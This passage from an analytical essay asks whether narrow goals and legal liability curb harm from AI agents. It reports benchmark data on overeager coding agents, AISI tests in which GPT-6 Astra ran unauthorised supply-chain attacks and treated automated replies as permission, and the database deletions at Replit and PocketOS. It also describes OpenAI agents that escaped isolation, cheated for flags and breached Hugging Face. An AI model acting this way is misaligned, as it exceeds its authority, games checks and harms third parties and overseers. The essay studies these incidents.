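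If Gallow and Thorstad are right, broad goals are less likely to lead to extreme power-seeking than Bostrom feared, so narrowing them prevents less of it. Thorstad expects an agent to hold back because it cares about several things, which is a matter of coverage and has little to do with scope. Neither argument is very reassuring about ordinary side effects, such as the deletion of .env.old, because an agent can cause them without any interest in power.

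### Small goals that leave more out

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem from the first section, an agent that optimises an incomplete objective pushes every omitted feature to its lowest value if it reaches a final state. They note that this result might not be bad, because the gains in the other features could make up for the losses, or the lowest values could be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the result must be bad.

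The model assumes that people want more of every feature, that the features compete for limited resources, and that the agent optimises its objective as far as it can. The extra condition on how the features trade off is that, for any level of overall value, the set of possible states at least that good must be closed and bounded. This roughly means that no feature can rise or fall forever while overall value stays at or above that level. If the condition holds for every level and at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, an agent with an incomplete objective will eventually push overall value below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, so without the condition this outcome is not guaranteed for at least some incomplete objectives.

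As an example that meets the condition, suppose a software team measures value as x + y, where x is speed and y is security. Reaching speed x takes 2ˣ hours, reaching security y takes 2ʸ hours, and the team has 32 hours in total. An agent whose objective includes only speed keeps moving hours from security to speed.

| Speed | Security | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
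| 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| 4.99 | −2.2 | 2.8 |
| 4.999 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

Because speed can't go above 5 but security can keep falling, gaining the last thousandths of a unit of speed lowers security by several units. If each unit of speed gained lowered security by exactly one unit, the condition would fail, and overall value would stay the same no matter how much speed the agent gained.

The agent does some good before it does harm, so limiting the size of the outcome can make a bad omission from the objective fairly harmless. If the team had asked for a speed of 4 and the agent had stopped there, overall value would have risen from 6.8 to 8, even though the objective left out security. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in their recommendation system, where value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Marklund and colleagues therefore list the result among work on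 limiting how hard a system optimises.

But people often make goals smaller by leaving things out. In the recommendation example, the squares of the four features can sum to at most 100. The table shows the total value after full optimisation if the objective weights the features it includes equally.

| Features in the objective | Level of each included feature | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
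| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

An objective with only one feature, such as advertising revenue, is the simplest to write and measure but produces the worst result. Replacing "keep the site worth visiting" with "increase clicks" makes the goal look narrower but may make the agent more harmful.

Adding to an objective carelessly can also cause trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers objectives that give a small reward for something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose finishing a project earns 100 points, but the agent then has to wait 10,000 steps before it can finish another, so it averages about 0.01 points per step. If the objective also gives 5 points per step for holding the access that the project requires, the agent scores highest by keeping the access and never finishing. A developer who wants better coverage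 therefore has to add things that people value for their own sake and avoid small bonuses for apparent progress.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that a person update the objective while the agent works. The agent improves some features for a while, then the person checks how resources are divided and sets a new objective. In their model, this can benefit the person even under pessimistic assumptions about how the agent behaves between updates. Their results also support impact penalties.

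This argument supports goals that are narrow in time more than goals that are narrow in coverage. Short jobs give the person more chances to notice that security has fallen and put it back on the list. The method works only if someone can see the damage and reverse it, so it would help with a slow decline in the quality of recommendations, but not with losing the only copy of a password file.

### Telling coding agents what they may touch

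Qu and colleagues' benchmark tests actual agents in 500 scenarios, with about 7,500 runs across four agent products and six underlying models. Every request is harmless, and an agent can complete it without overreaching. The scenarios contain traps, like the credentials file in the five-file directory. A program checks the agent's commands and file changes, and counts the run as overeager if the agent falls into any trap.

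Qu and colleagues tested each scenario with three scripted ways of working, ranging from cautious to overeager. They kept a scenario only if the overeager version triggered a trap that the cautious one avoided. People rechecked 50 runs and found that the program had missed no overeager behaviour, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. The true rates of overeager behaviour may therefore be somewhat lower than the reported ones.

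In a pilot study, Qu and colleagues tested whether telling an agent its limits affects how often it is overeager. They wrote two versions of each of 76 requests, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. The table gives the share of Claude Code's runs that were overeager with each of three models.

| Model running in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
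| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Removing the statement made the GLM-4.6 agent overreach in 13 scenarios where it had behaved well, and no scenario changed in the other direction. If the statement had no effect, all 13 changes would go the same way about one time in 4,000.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Repeating the MiniMax test without the statement, but with a different random seed, gave a rate of 6.6 per cent instead of 21.1. In the main benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways, including the style of the request and the number of distracting files, the effect of stating the limits for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Qu and colleagues regard the pilot figures as an upper bound because they chose the pilot's scenarios by hand.

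They also doubt that an agent with a low rate in the first column has understood its limits. If the request lists what the agent may touch, the agent can check each action against the list without working out that the credentials matter or that the user would be upset to lose them. Users rarely write such lists, so a benchmark that always supplied one would make agents look safer than they are in ordinary use.

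The experiment can't show that the agent is only matching text, since an agent that understood its user well would also do better with clearer instructions. The difference matters when the list is incomplete, because an agent that only matches text won't protect anything the list's author forgot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same weakness in incomplete objectives.

The statement of authorised scope limits how the agent may do the task, but the user wants a tidy folder in both versions. The pilot is therefore evidence for giving agents clearer limits, but not for giving them less ambitious tasks.

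The framework, which is the software that gives the model its tools and controls when it must stop for approval, made a larger difference. For the three models that Qu and colleagues tested in every framework, overeager rates were between 5.4 and 27.7 per cent in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which ran with permissive settings. Rates were between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent in OpenHands, which pauses for approval before it continues. Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 27.7 per cent in Claude Code and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands on the same benchmark.

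OpenHands also completed about 75 per cent of its tasks, compared with 70 per cent for Claude Code, so its caution did not obviously make it less useful. But its overeager rates exclude runs that timed out, and the completion rates don't account for the time a person would spend answering questions. The frameworks also differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole difference in damage. Still, this is the best evidence so far for the third view, because the damage varied between frameworks even though the goals were the same.

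The benchmark provides less evidence about large goals, because all its tasks are small. Its results show that a small goal doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but not whether a larger one would have been worse.

A fair comparison would also have to measure the damage for the same amount of work. Suppose a company divides one large job into ten small ones, each with an independent 5.4 per cent chance of overreach. The chance of overreach in at least one of the ten is about 43 per cent. If the chance for each job is 0.2 per cent, the combined chance is only about 2 per cent. The real numbers should be lower because ordinary jobs contain fewer traps than the benchmark's, but dividing the job helps only if it reduces the total risk across all ten pieces. To measure this, researchers would have to give one agent the same permissions and the same total work, in pieces of different sizes.

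### GPT-6 Astra in simulated security tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a case where writing down an agent's limits wasn't enough to make the agent respect them, although the benchmark might suggest it would be. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its public release. The model had to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, which is a limited job with a definite end. Language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not harm any real system. The testers also switched off the classifiers that normally block unauthorised attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

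Astra carried out several kinds of attack that the testers hadn't authorised, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Eastern Eye reports that the zero comes from a smaller set of tests. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on, so many victims of a real attack would be third parties.

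Astra had a small, specific task, but it sometimes went far beyond the task's limits while doing it. It didn't need to want power or plan years ahead to do this, and the Institute's results don't suggest that it did either of these things. This is closer to the flooded workshop than to the usual story about an AI with a grand ambition.

Vague instructions are one possible explanation. After agents behaved in unauthorised ways in an earlier evaluation, the Institute noted that it hadn't explicitly told them what they weren't allowed to do on the internet. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the Institute thought clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour.

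The Institute checked this idea in its tests of Astra by tightening the instructions to limit Astra to a list of local systems and rule out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets on the internet, Help Net Security reports. The clearer wording may have helped, since these attacks were only occasional, but it wasn't reliable. By contrast, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 stayed within its stated limits in all 76 pilot scenarios. The models and tasks were very different, though, and an agent's job in a security test is to break into things, which may make it easier to overstep.

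Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This weakens the reassurance Thorstad draws from GPT-4o's answer about cancer research, because a model may know that people would object to an action and still find a reason to take it.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two earlier models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In OpenHands, asking before continuing was associated with very low rates of overreach. Astra's behaviour shows how that protection could disappear if a company keeps the request for approval but removes the person who answers it. Branwen's argument about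 the cost of supervision gives companies a reason to do this.

The 29.2 per cent figure does not estimate how often Astra would attack strangers in normal use, where OpenAI's usual safeguards are meant to block such attacks. Astra may also have noticed that the environment was simulated. This could have made it more careful, because it suspected a test, or less careful, because nobody could get hurt. The Institute regards this as the main limitation of its results, but it thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. Real incidents during earlier evaluations, which prompted these tests, are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

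By contrast, OpenAI's safety overview of the model states that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be true, since the Institute looked for one kind of failure in one kind of task, while OpenAI was describing its alignment evaluations as a whole.

Fewer violations also don't guarantee less damage. If a new model overreaches half as often as the old one but does five times as much harm each time, the expected damage is two and a half times as high. OpenAI's system card for Astra warns that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An agent with that ability could do a lot of damage even while working on a very small task.

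## Whether the law makes developers pay for side effects

Customers who lose data because of an agent can complain or leave. Third parties have no contract to cancel, so they rely mainly on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. The share of their losses that developers pay for therefore depends largely on what third parties can prove in court and how much the defendant can pay.

Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain in *Aligned with Whom?* why better engineering can't replace such rules. They distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI system's goals are consistent with those of its operator, from *social alignment*, in which its goals take account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a system to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias, but the system learns the bias anyway from names and addresses. In another, Mark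 builds a recommendation system that keeps people on his website but increases political polarisation, and he carries on when he finds out. A better system would solve Ted's problem, but Mark already has the system he wants, so only outside pressure, such as laws or social norms, is likely to change it.

### One damaged server under three legal rules

Suppose a furniture retailer asks an agent to match its competitors' prices overnight. The agent does the job, but sends so many requests to a small wholesaler's website that the server crashes and the stock records become unreadable. The wholesaler has never dealt with the retailer or the agent's developer. It could sue either or both.

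*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to others. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The developer may have been careless if it never tested how the agent collects data from websites, and the retailer may have been careless if it switched off a limit on requests. If both were careless, a court could divide the damages between them.

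The wholesaler must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the damage, which is harder than proving that the agent caused it. Suppose a careful developer would have limited the agent to 1,000 requests a minute, but this developer set no limit. If the server crashed at 600 requests a minute, it would have crashed even with the limit, so a claim based on the missing limit fails.

Some legal scholars worry that courts can't judge carelessness when nobody understands how a model makes its decisions. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already judge car makers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and judge human drivers without understanding their brains. Finding an expert witness may be harder, because many independent testers used to work for AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

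To reduce this burden, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule. It extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine under which some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer negligent without further proof. A stronger version would make the developer prove it had been careful. The wholesaler would benefit only if the court agreed that flooding a website with requests was a clear malfunction.

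Under *strict liability*, the wholesaler would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage, and the defendant would pay however careful it had been. *Your AI Breaks It?* by Weil gives the examples of someone whose blasting hits you with rubble and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Weil thinks that developing frontier AI belongs in this category. A court would have to agree before the wholesaler could use the rule, and a price-checking agent seems to fit that description much less well than a model that can break into well-protected systems.

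Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability charges developers for harm to outsiders without crediting them for benefits to outsiders. Suppose that releasing a security tool would earn its developer $10 million, save other companies $50 million, and cause $30 million of damage when criminals used it. Society would gain $30 million overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose $20 million, so it would not release the tool. In a negligence case, the court could consider the benefits and find the release reasonable.

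*Product liability* makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. No US state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, so the wholesaler's claim might fail on that question. The wholesaler would also have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular item, such as a missing bolt in a car. Every copy of this agent might behave the same way, so the wholesaler would probably have to prove that the design is defective.

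Under one test, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than consumers expect. This test may be little help to a stranger harmed by the product. Ramakrishnan cites a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by someone injured when a third party turned the fertiliser into a weapon. The claim failed because the victim couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, the agent's customers are retailers, who may be satisfied with it. Product liability also applies only to products that are sold or distributed, so it wouldn't cover an agent that escaped from its developer's internal tests and damaged the same server.

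| Rule | What the wholesaler must prove | Who would pay | Position in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the damage | Developer, retailer or both, depending on who was careless | Applies now |
| Strict liability | That the agent caused the damage | Probably the developer, however careful | Courts or legislatures would have to extend it to AI |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the damage | Developer, and possibly other sellers | Depends on whether the court treats software as a product |

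The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals and does not cover data they use for professional purposes. It could help someone who lost family photographs from a home server, but the wholesaler would have to rely on other national laws.

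### Losses beyond the damaged property

Suppose the crash costs the wholesaler $200,000 and the shops that order through its website $300,000 in lost sales. The wholesaler can at least argue that the agent damaged its property. The shops have suffered *pure economic loss*, a financial loss that doesn't result from physical harm to them or their property. US courts generally refuse compensation for such losses unless the two sides had a special relationship. In 1927, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a company that had hired a steamboat and lost the use of it after a dry dock operator negligently damaged the propeller.

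If the wholesaler has a one-in-four chance of winning, the expected compensation is $50,000, a tenth of the total damage. In the earlier model of scope, someone who bears a tenth of the damage chooses a scope of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for someone who bears all of it.

The same rule could protect the developer of an agent that deceives people. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does this by defrauding a stranger. A person who did that would be liable for fraud, but the agent isn't a legal person, and its developer was only careless and caused only a financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot says plausible things about the market. The trader owes nothing to people who lose money by following the parrot's tips. Existing negligence law treats the parrot and the fraudulent agent the same way,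 although almost everyone would see a difference between them.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. This is narrower than a duty to prevent every financial loss. It wouldn't make a programming teacher liable whenever a former student committed online fraud. The duty concerns how the agent behaves, so it would apply equally to an agent filling one small order and an agent running a company.

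### What an agent has authority to do

The retailer might say that it never authorised the agent to overload anyone's server. When one person (the agent) does a job for another (the principal), *agency law* deals with such claims. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent's *actual authority* includes both the principal's explicit instructions and *implied authority*, which is whatever the agent can reasonably understand the job to require.

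In one example, a principal asks an agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight so that it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent can choose between a $95 courier and a $75 postal service, because the principal left that choice open. If the agent spends $150, it has exceeded its authority and may have to pay the extra $50 itself.

This threat helps keep human agents within their instructions, but a software agent has no money to lose. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. If that was more than the user had implicitly authorised, the bot could not pay for the mistake, so someone else had to.

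Implied authority matters more when the goal is broad. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The user hasn't said which platforms the agent may use, whether it may delegate to other agents, or when it must ask for consent. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

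An agent's authority mainly determines what its principal has agreed to. For injuries to strangers, *vicarious liability* is more relevant. It makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even if the employer was careful, and some scholars want to extend it to AI agents. It covers only acts within the scope of employment, which excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer at all. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies but gets into an unrelated conversation and defrauds someone. It would be hard to argue that the fraud was part of the agent's job.

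A narrow task could therefore limit the principal's liability, because more of what the agent might do would be unrelated to it. Almost anything that makes money is related to a broad goal like "keep the business profitable". But forbidding a particular method wouldn't necessarily protect the principal. If the retailer had told the agent not to overload websites and it crashed the server anyway, it would still have done so while collecting prices for the retailer.

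Detailed instructions could even increase the principal's liability. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies the test that courts use to distinguish employees from independent contractors. Someone who controls how the work is done is usually an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who specifies only the result has usually hired a contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's careless methods. By analogy, a retailer that told its agent which websites to visit and how often would be more exposed to liability than one that told it only to match competitors' prices.

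Yao applies the test to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that Heyneman had authorised the agent to get him into Davos but not to agree to the sponsorship. The developer or deployer might be liable if the agent had no spending cap and didn't have to ask first. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it unrestricted authority to sign contracts.

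Yao also applies the doctrine of *frolic and detour*. An employer is liable for harm an employee causes on a small detour from a delivery, but not if the employee has abandoned the delivery for a trip of their own, which is a frolic. When an agent replaces the user's objective with another, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Strict liability here depends on courts treating the agent as a product, which is still uncertain in the US.

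If courts adopted this approach, users would have less reason to keep their instructions narrow, and developers would have more reason to restrict what their agents can do. But Ramakrishnan thinks the comparison with employees focuses on the wrong party, and that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably rather than whether the model did. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. It may have been reasonable for the model to trust the database, but the developer should still be liable if it was careless in supplying it.

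### A standard for a "reasonable agent"

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would tell developers what reasonable care requires. It has four parts:

- Before an action that is irreversible, affects third parties, costs a significant amount or has legal consequences, the agent describes the action and gets confirmation.
- When it gives advice that people may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
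- During long jobs, and especially when it enters a sensitive area, it checks that it is still pursuing what the user wanted.
- The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

A court could check for these features without understanding the model's internal workings. If the records were missing, the court could hold that against whoever was supposed to keep them. With the records, the wholesaler would have an easier case because it could see when the agent began flooding the website and whether anyone had approved that.

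A user who makes an informed choice to let an agent work without asking first would bear more of the blame, but Yao wouldn't let that choice excuse everything. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after its contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly let it fix bugs and write blog posts with little supervision and hadn't read the post. Under Yao's standard, permission to blog would not include permission to publish false accusations about a stranger.

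The standard is only a proposal, though some coding agents already ask before running commands or connecting to a network. It would do little to discourage ambitious goals, because a developer could sell an agent for year-long projects and still meet the standard by making it ask at the right moments. The third view predicts this kind of outcome. The standard could also miss accidents caused by actions that nobody recognises as risky. Reading a public web page hardly seems to need confirmation, even if the agent is about to do it 50,000 times.

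### Why victims may recover less than they lose

Negligence requires foreseeable harm, and a developer may say it couldn't have predicted a particular crash. Yao discusses the reply that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if nobody can predict each one. This reply may establish that the developer had some duty of care, but it doesn't help a court divide the blame between developer and user.

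The wholesaler must also find out whose agent it was. That is easier if the agent runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can log what it did. If the developer published the model for anyone to download, victims may be unable to show which model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly counteracts this incentive, because a court may consider that choice careless.

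Contracts can move the cost between developer and user. Suppose the retailer pays the wholesaler $200,000 and then tries to recover the money from the developer, but their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, which are $5,000. The developer would bear 2.5 per cent of the loss, so it would have little reason to train a more careful agent, though the retailer would have a strong reason to give its next agent a smaller job. The wholesaler never agreed to the cap and could still sue the developer directly, if it could prove its case.

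A defendant also can't pay more than it has. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with assets of $5 billion chooses between three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the expected damage, first counting only the damage the developer could pay for and then counting all of it.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
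|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer more reason to be careful, because good precautions may let it escape liability altogether. With these numbers, that would be true if courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer could then avoid liability by spending $50 million, less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic programme. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

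### Disasters too large for any company to pay for

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, but argues that courts could change it. Ordinary damages can make a company pay for insurable risks, but not for disasters so large that nobody could enforce the award afterwards.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes combining strict liability with *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Courts would award them in "near misses", cases of smaller harm connected with a risk of disaster. Suppose one in every 10,000 break-ins by a certain kind of agent caused a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster would be $100 million per break-in. No company could pay $1 trillion after the event, but a large one could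 pay $100 million for each break-in and would have a strong reason to prevent more of them.

Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, so courts or legislatures would have to change it. Weil also suggests that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance. The required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance could ensure that a small developer's victims received some compensation, and an insurer might charge more to cover a dangerous agent.

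Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth to them.

Weil conceded another problem with using near misses in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A company might eliminate the small accidents without doing much to prevent the related disaster. For example, it could block its agent from the systems where previous break-ins occurred but leave the agent just as willing to break into others. Weil would therefore base punitive damages heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Judges would find that hard to estimate for a disaster that has never happened.

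Some disasters may have no near misses. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability doesn't work well for these. It also doesn't work well for racing between companies. If one company's progress leads its rivals to move faster and take less care, Weil doesn't think courts could or should make that company pay for the resulting harm.

Ramakrishnan objects more generally that liability discourages developers from investigating risks. If a developer tests an agent and finds that it sometimes attacks other people's servers, future victims can use the test to show that the agent caused their losses and that the developer knew of the danger, which may expose the developer to punitive damages. The developer can also use its tests to show that it was careful, but that may not outweigh the risk. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, since evidence of bad conduct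 would still raise the damages. Larger punitive awards, which Weil's proposal needs, could make developers even more reluctant to investigate.

Manufacturers of other dangerous products have similar incentives, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. With AI, much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that don't look for harms or employ independent investigators, and could sometimes make directors pay personally. Ramakrishnan doubts this would be enough and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

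### Statutes and lawsuits so far

California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't liable because the system acted autonomously. Neither the retailer nor the developer could argue in its defense that the agent alone had decided to send so many requests. The wholesaler would still have to prove the rest of its case. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Yao points out that neither law specifies how to divide responsibility between developer and user.

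The AI-LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. Another federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. A duty limited to users would not help the wholesaler, which was not a user.

The early US lawsuits that Ramakrishnan describes are mostly about chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, not agents that damaged a stranger's property. In 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases. Settlements can compensate families, but they don't create a precedent that the wholesaler could use.

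Lawsuits can also hurt a company by revealing how it behaved. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, claims that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they have to pay. If so, the law discourages harm more than the compensation victims receive would indicate.

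### Whether courts penalise broad goals

Under negligence law, a developer that has taken reasonable care usually pays nothing for accidents that still happen. Suppose an agent causes an average of $10 of damage to strangers per job, and no reasonable precaution would reduce this. Under strict liability, someone would have to pay the $10, so nobody would run jobs worth less than that. Under negligence, even a job worth $1 would go ahead, because a careful developer pays nothing. Negligence gives developers a reason to make agents careful, but a much weaker reason to have them do less.

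Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shop because it is prettier. The extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for that reason. A retailer that has its agent check 1,000 websites instead of ten is in a similar position. A court would probably ask whether the agent had sensible limits on its requests, not whether the retailer needed so many prices.

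Weil infers that negligence law can't address harm from AI behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, since no precaution was available. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can decide that the activity itself was unreasonable. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, a judge said that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there at all. A drug company can also be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. A developer that released an agent knowing that it might do serious harm that nobody could prevent could be liable on the same basis.

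Current US law can penalise a developer for giving an agent a broad goal if pursuing that goal is unreasonably dangerous no matter how careful the developer is. In ordinary cases, it mostly penalises careless development and use. The breadth of the goal still matters indirectly, because a court may expect more testing and supervision for an agent that will run a business for a year than for one that will update prices overnight. The developer can meet that expectation by spending more on precautions, without narrowing the goal.

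## Whether developers and customers turn away from agents that overreach

A lawsuit can take years, but a developer can respond to an accident within days by cancelling a release, stopping a training run or cutting off an agent's internet access. Customers can cancel a subscription just as quickly. Several agents have now done enough damage to show how companies respond in practice. A company that no longer trusts an agent can restrict what it can reach, train it to be more careful, monitor it more closely or give it a smaller goal, and only the last of these would directly support Grace's view.

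### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change anything without his permission. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised a refund, and the company began separating the databases its agent uses during development from those that hold live data. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS.

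Losses like these should do the most to narrow agents' goals, because they are quick, visible and fall on the buyer. But Replit restricted its agent's access to live data and kept selling an agent that builds whole applications from a short request. The restriction left customers with less reason to give the agent smaller jobs.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had a small job with a clear end. It had to exploit a flaw in one piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it had succeeded. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

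The agents got round both restrictions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

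Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found their flags by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they found them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

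OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. It also says they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it to launch further attacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services were affected. OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

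Hugging Face had to contain the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported that one of his employees, who helped write the company's account of the attack, said publicly that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

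OpenAI's losses came mostly from its own response. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's most advanced research while it tightened security. Delays don't compensate Hugging Face, but they can discourage OpenAI from taking the same risk again, much as paying damages would. Developers can therefore take more of the harm into account than courts make them pay for.

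### Small tasks and wider aims

OpenAI had given each agent a narrow task, but some stopped working on theirs and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. METR found that some agents even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help others.

This resembles instrumental convergence, since access and information were useful for many different tasks. Gallow found no general reason to expect agents to collect resources, but resources seemed likely to help these agents, which had run out of legitimate options and had plenty of time. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence that they wanted power in general, because the projects that led to the attack were attempts to pass a test.

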